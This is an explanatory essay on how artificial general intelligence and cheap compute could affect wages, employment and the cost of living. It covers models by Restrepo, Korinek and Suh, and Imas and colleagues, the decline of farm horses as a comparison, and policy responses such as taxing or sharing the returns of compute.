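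When Smith reposted his 2024 essay in 2026, he clarified that he had claimed only that people might keep such jobs. One possible reason is a limit on the amount of AI that doesn't also limit people, such as a shortage of chips. A shortage of energy wouldn't help in the same way, because people need energy too. If data centre owners can easily turn more energy into more AI, they may bid up the price of energy until other people cannot afford electricity, manufactured goods or even food. Smith doubts it will be that easy, because the cost of a chip factory has been doubling every four years. But he now presents the essay as a case for legal limits on how much land and energy data centres can use.

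In March 2024, in *Conversation with Noah Smith*, the blogger Steve Newman asked Smith why anyone who cared only about output would use resources to feed and house slow human workers when the same resources could build more chip factories. Smith replied that the answer depends on the technology. They agreed that people would have plenty of work if nature or the law limited the resources going into AI, and that people could do without jobs if governments shared out the wealth. If neither happened and AI could replace every human skill, many people would become very poor.

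### What a person's work is worth when compute can replace it

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) calculated what would happen to wages if AGI existed and the supply of compute kept growing. He divides work into two kinds. "Bottleneck" work, which probably includes producing energy, moving goods and doing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. "Supplementary" work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay at the same level while everything else grows.

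In Restrepo's model, AI eventually takes part in all the essential work. Suppose AI produced all the energy and people made all the deliveries. As compute grew and the number of people did not, there would be ever more energy but the same number of deliveries. Extra compute would soon be worth much more in deliveries than in energy, so AI would start delivering too. Restrepo points out that this is compatible with Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, though it seems to contradict it. When one country is much larger than the other, it makes both goods, and its costs set their prices. If A, the fast worker in the first example, could be copied a thousand times, some copies would make deliveries, and B could charge no more for a delivery than they did.

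Wages therefore have a ceiling:

**highest wage = price of compute × compute needed to do the same work.**

Wages approach this ceiling in essential work but stay below it in the non-essential work that people still do, because otherwise AI would take over that work too.

Suppose it takes 10 units of compute to do what a bookkeeper does in an hour. A basket of food and household goods takes 5 units to produce, and the bookkeeper's rent is $1,000 a month.

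| | Costly compute | Cheap compute |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a unit of compute | $5 | $0.20 |
| Highest hourly wage | $50 | $2 |
| Price of a basket of goods | $25 | $1 |
| Baskets an hour's wage buys | 2 | 2 |
| Hours of work needed to pay the rent | 20 | 500 |

Cheap compute cuts both the bookkeeper's wage and the price of everything made with compute by 96%. In Restrepo's main model, compute and human work are the only scarce resources, so the bookkeeper can buy as much as before. The last row adds land, which his main model leaves out and which does not become cheaper when compute does. The 500 hours of work a month in that row is more than 16 hours a day. A reader commenting on *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* likewise wrote that much depends on whether wages or the prices of the goods people want fall faster.

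Costs other than wages could also eliminate a job. For example, office space, insurance and the risk of mistakes might cost an employer $6 an hour more for a bookkeeper than for an AI. If the compute needed to do the same work costs $50 an hour, the employer could pay the bookkeeper up to $44. If it costs $2, employing the bookkeeper would cost $4 an hour more than using the AI, even if the bookkeeper worked for nothing.

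Average wages can rise in this model while labour's share of income falls towards zero. Suppose 100 bookkeepers each do work that would take 10 units of compute an hour, or 1,000 units in total. If the economy also has 1,000 units of machine compute, the bookkeepers earn half of all income. If it has 99,000 units, they earn 1%, although an hour's pay still buys each of them two baskets of goods. If an hour's pay bought only one and a half baskets before AGI, they are better off, but almost all the growth has gone to the owners of compute.

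The real economy may be far from that point. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10²¹. By those estimates, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the computers' combined capacity. But the estimate for computers dates from 2023, and AI may need far less computation than a brain does for the same task, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic.

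Individual workers can also lose in ways the average doesn't show. If a better algorithm can do an hour of the bookkeeper's work with 1 unit of compute instead of 10, while the basket still takes 5, an hour's pay buys only a fifth of a basket. If a shortage of compute is holding automation back, wages change gradually as compute accumulates. But if automation requires an algorithm nobody has found yet, wages drop at once when someone finds one for the last task that only those workers could do.

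### Why wages could fall from today's level

In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's work, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are much less sure that workers would gain. Scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit production however much compute there is. Restrepo's model also assumes that doubling every kind of work doubles people's welfare, but people can have enough of some things, and they want others mainly because few people have them. If the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power, they might not have to pay workers the value of what they produce.

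Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will keep growing so fast. The yearly improvement in the speed of ordinary processors fell from 52% around 2000 to 4% in 2015–18. This is weak evidence about AI, because the chips it runs on have kept improving for longer. Better algorithms also improved language models between 2014 and 2023 by as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute. Even if compute grew more slowly, labour's share of income would still fall, but later.

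Their most important objection is that Restrepo compares a world with AGI to one in which no work is automated, even though today's workers already use computers and other machines that make them more productive. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows how much the starting point matters. In its model, producing anything requires many different tasks. Machines can do the simpler ones, and over time they become able to do more complex ones, but only people can do the rest. Automation makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the work that still needs people. But it also crowds people into fewer tasks, which lowers their pay. The productivity gain has the larger effect at first, so pay rises, but later the crowding outweighs it and pay falls.

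People lose their scarcity completely when

**share of tasks that machines can do = machines' capacity ÷ (machines' capacity + people's capacity).**

If machines can do as much work as people, this happens once they can do half the tasks. If they can do ten times as much work, it happens at 91% of tasks. In one example with that larger capacity, wages rise steeply until about 80% of tasks are automated, then fall by about 85% as automation goes from 83% to 91%. A country could therefore have decades of rising wages from automation and then a sudden fall, without any change in the kind of technology.

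After that point, a worker in the basic model earns what workers would have earned with no machines. This is consistent with Restrepo's result that average wages end up at least as high as before automation began, but it would still be a severe loss for people used to today's wages. The simulations begin with machines doing 61% of tasks, and their figures imply that full automation would lower wages by about 64% from that starting level.

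| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Keep rising, as output grows by about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | All tasks | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| AGI in 5 years | All tasks | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | A large share quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover after about 9 years |

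In the last scenario, wages recover because investors keep building machines until the remaining human tasks are scarce again. This recovery depends on being able to build more of everything. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and assume that it earns 10% of all income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual. A society could keep wages from collapsing by reserving enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest, or by slowing automation, but would give up a growing amount of output.

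These scenarios are illustrations, with dates based on AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 guess that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. They assume that everyone works at whatever wage the market offers. If some people turned down low wages, or if wage floors and the costs of employing someone deterred hiring, some of the fall in wages would become a fall in employment.

### Gradual and sudden job loss

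*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), by Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind, models how that fall in employment might happen. It distinguishes an AI's competence at tasks from its ability to coordinate with others. Greater competence raises what each member of a firm produces. Better coordination lets the firm grow larger before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting goals cancel out the benefits of size.

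People's one advantage over AI in this model is that their strengths differ. Suppose a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer has the opposite scores. A firm's output depends heavily on its weaker skill. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in each skill, so it can outperform copies of an AI that scores 4 in each, even though the AI is more balanced than any member of the team. In one version of the model, AI about as capable as the average person cuts these specialists' wages by 30% but puts none of them out of work, because they still earn far more than the lowest wage they would accept.

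Imas and colleagues then raise the reservation wage until it equals the cost of running one copy of the AI, and compare two scenarios. In the first, people and AI work in the same firm. As the AI's score for both skills rises from 3 to about 3.3, the firm gradually replaces its specialists until none are left. In the second, twelve specialists work in human-only firms, and the AI gets better only at coordinating. All twelve keep their jobs until the AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85. Firms made up entirely of AI can then undercut the human ones, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once.

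A simpler example shows why the second path is so abrupt. Suppose a copy of an AI costs $10 an hour to run, people in human-only firms each produce six units an hour, and nobody will work for less than $12 an hour.

| Units an AI produces per hour | AI's cost per unit | Most a human-only firm can pay per hour | People with jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $5.00 | $30 | All |
| 3 | $3.33 | $20 | All |
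| 4 | $2.50 | $15 | All |
| 6 | $1.67 | $10 | None |

Here the employment rate can't be used to predict job losses, but wages halve before anyone loses a job. In reality, people differ in the lowest wage they will accept and some firms are more efficient than others, so the job losses would be more spread out. A minimum wage would make them more sudden, because everyone would stop working at the same point.

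Teams of AI agents still coordinate badly. Imas and colleagues cite estimates implying that doubling the number of agents in a team raises its output by only 39% to 60%. In their model, that favours gradual changes within existing firms, which fits the evidence that employers have so far hired fewer young people without dismissing more staff. They stress that the model is not a forecast, but it suggests that tests of how well an AI does individual tasks could miss the improvement that matters most for jobs, which is better coordination between agents.

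### What happened to horses

People who expect AI to make human work worthless often compare people to horses. American farms had 21.4 million horses in 1915 and 10.8 million at the start of 1939, according to *1938* (2013), a blog post on farm animals. Southeast AgNet (2026) reports that by 1954 farms had about 4.1 million horses and mules combined, while the number of tractors had grown from about 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million.

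Horses could still pull things in 1954, and pulling was still their comparative advantage. But a horse's work has to cover its upkeep. Suppose a horse costs $100 a year to feed, stable and look after, and does work worth $130. If tractors reduce the value of that work to $90, the horse is still useful, but the farmer loses $10 a year by keeping it. Smith notes that food for horses became cheaper. He thinks the resources people could use more profitably elsewhere were urban land and the time spent caring for the animals.

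The average price of a farm horse fell by only 20% between 1910–14 and 1939, from $105.85 to $84.40 before adjusting for inflation, while the number of horses fell by half. Farmers could respond to lower demand by breeding fewer foals, so much of the adjustment came through the number of horses rather than their price. The number of people does not shrink to match the demand for their work, so if machines reduced that demand as quickly as they reduced demand for horses, wages and employment would have to fall much further than horse prices did.

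People have several protections that horses lacked. They can own land, shares and data centres, and so gain from the machines that replace them. Someone who owns nothing and cannot earn enough for food and rent has to depend on relatives, charity or the state. In a democracy, that person can vote for taxes on AI or limits on its energy use, and Smith thinks most governments would act before people starved. His own examples show that governments have not always done so. Farms growing crops for distant buyers take most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. Many people also think that cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

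People may also prefer to buy some things from other people. Thompson and colleagues give sport as an example, since spectators want to see human effort. Restrepo doubts that this preference would survive in areas such as medicine, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Jobs that depend on this preference also need customers with an income. If most income goes to a few owners, the number of such jobs will depend on how many singers, waiters and therapists those owners want.

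### Could people go on trading with one another?

People shut out of an AI economy could, in principle, work for one another as they do now. Farmers would still know how to farm, and roofers would still know how to mend roofs. If they were as productive as before, they should be able to live as well as before, no matter how productive machines became.

Restrepo uses this idea to prove that average wages cannot fall below their level before automation. He imagines moving a small but representative group of workers into a "no-AGI zone", where they produce what they did before. If they produced more there than in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output. But total output in a competitive economy is already as high as it can be, so their work in the AI economy must be worth at least as much as in the zone.

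As he acknowledges, the proof fails if production needs anything scarce besides compute and human skill, because the zone then has to compete for it. Suppose 1,000 people use 2,000 acres to produce goods worth $40 million a year. At an annual rent of $200 an acre, the land costs them $400,000. If companies offer $25,000 an acre to use the same land for data centres and solar panels, the rent rises to $50 million, which is more than the value of everything the group produces. The farmers and roofers can then no longer afford the land they need for their work, even though they are as skilled as before.

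If the group owns the land, they benefit from the higher rent. They can keep farming, or rent out the land for $50,000 each and pay for somewhere else to live. Restrepo similarly argues that even if AGI did not expand the supply of land and energy, society's total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. But that protects everybody only if everybody owns some of these resources.

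Land is not enough to keep people at their old productivity. The farmer also needs diesel, fertiliser and spare parts, and the roofer needs tiles, nails and a van. A small group cannot make all these things, so it would have to expand to include a large part of today's industry or sell something to the AI economy to buy them. It would also have to replace worn-out machines and keep training engineers and doctors. People with useful skills would earn little from one another if they had to buy most of what they needed from outside, as happens in South Africa's townships.

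A group with nothing to sell to outsiders could not buy AI's cheap goods, so its members would have good reason to buy from one another. The argument therefore holds for people with a secure right to enough land, energy and equipment. A country could give its citizens that right, for example by reserving farmland and a share of its electricity for them. But it might be cheaper to charge AI companies for these resources and give people the money.

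### Obstacles that might become smaller

Some barriers to work exist today because the people they exclude are a small minority. Governments set minimum wages with the majority in mind, and most voters lose nothing if a few people cannot produce enough to be worth hiring at that wage. If cheap compute cut the value of most people's work to $2 an hour, a minimum wage of $7.25 would rule out nearly every job for them, and voters would probably demand a lower minimum or a subsidy for employers. A lower minimum would help only people who could live on $2 an hour and whose employers had almost no other costs in hiring them.

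Employers might also become more willing to adapt jobs, as they did when the pandemic made remote work necessary for most office staff. If most people needed simpler tasks or more supervision to work alongside AI, firms could spread the cost of redesigning the work over millions of jobs. But they would redesign those jobs only if it cost less than using AI to do them too.

The stigma of unemployment would probably weaken. An employer who sees a long gap in a CV may suspect that other firms had good reason to reject the applicant. If half of all applicants have such a gap, an employer can infer little from it about any one of them.

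The standards set by abler colleagues could fall in firms that employ only humans, where everyone would work with people of similar ability. They could rise in firms that mostly use AI, where today's most reliable workers could become the least reliable part of the process. Suppose, in Kremer's model, that a product requires five tasks and is worth $1,000 an hour if nothing goes wrong. Five AI systems that each preserve 99.9% of the product's value produce about $995 an hour. If a person who preserves 95% replaces one of them, output falls to about $946. The firm loses $49 an hour and saves only the cost of running one AI. If that cost is $10 an hour, the person would have to pay the firm $39 an hour to be worth hiring.

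### Obstacles that might become larger

Some of today's disadvantaged groups recover because other places or industries are doing well. The Kent pit village of Aylesham, for example, had jobs nearby. If the demand for human work fell everywhere at once, moving or commuting would help little. The American areas hit by Chinese imports gained jobs outside manufacturing, but that kind of recovery depends on growing industries in which employers prefer people to machines.

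Funding help through taxes on wages would also be harder. Suppose 75 of 100 adults work and earn $50,000 each, and the other 25 receive $20,000 each in benefits. A 13% tax on wages covers the cost. If only 25 work and 75 need benefits, the tax would have to be 120%, so the money would have to come from the owners of compute, land or other capital. Total income could be much larger than today, so a modest tax on it might be enough, but only if those owners could neither avoid the tax nor use their influence to block it. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource and sharing out what it earns. In his emails with Newman, Smith proposed nationalising natural resources and paying the proceeds to citizens, as Alaska does through its Permanent Fund.

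Wage subsidies would also be hard to fund. Denmark can afford its subsidized flex-jobs because most people pay taxes and don't need a subsidy. If nearly everyone needed one, the subsidies would amount to a general payment from the owners of machines to everyone else, and the government would have to decide whether to require work in return.

Competition with machines for resources could be the largest change. Local housing usually gets cheaper when a mine or factory closes. A displaced miner in Yorkshire had to find a new employer, but he did not have to compete with machines for housing and heating. An AI economy that used more land and electricity would raise the cost of living while wages fell.
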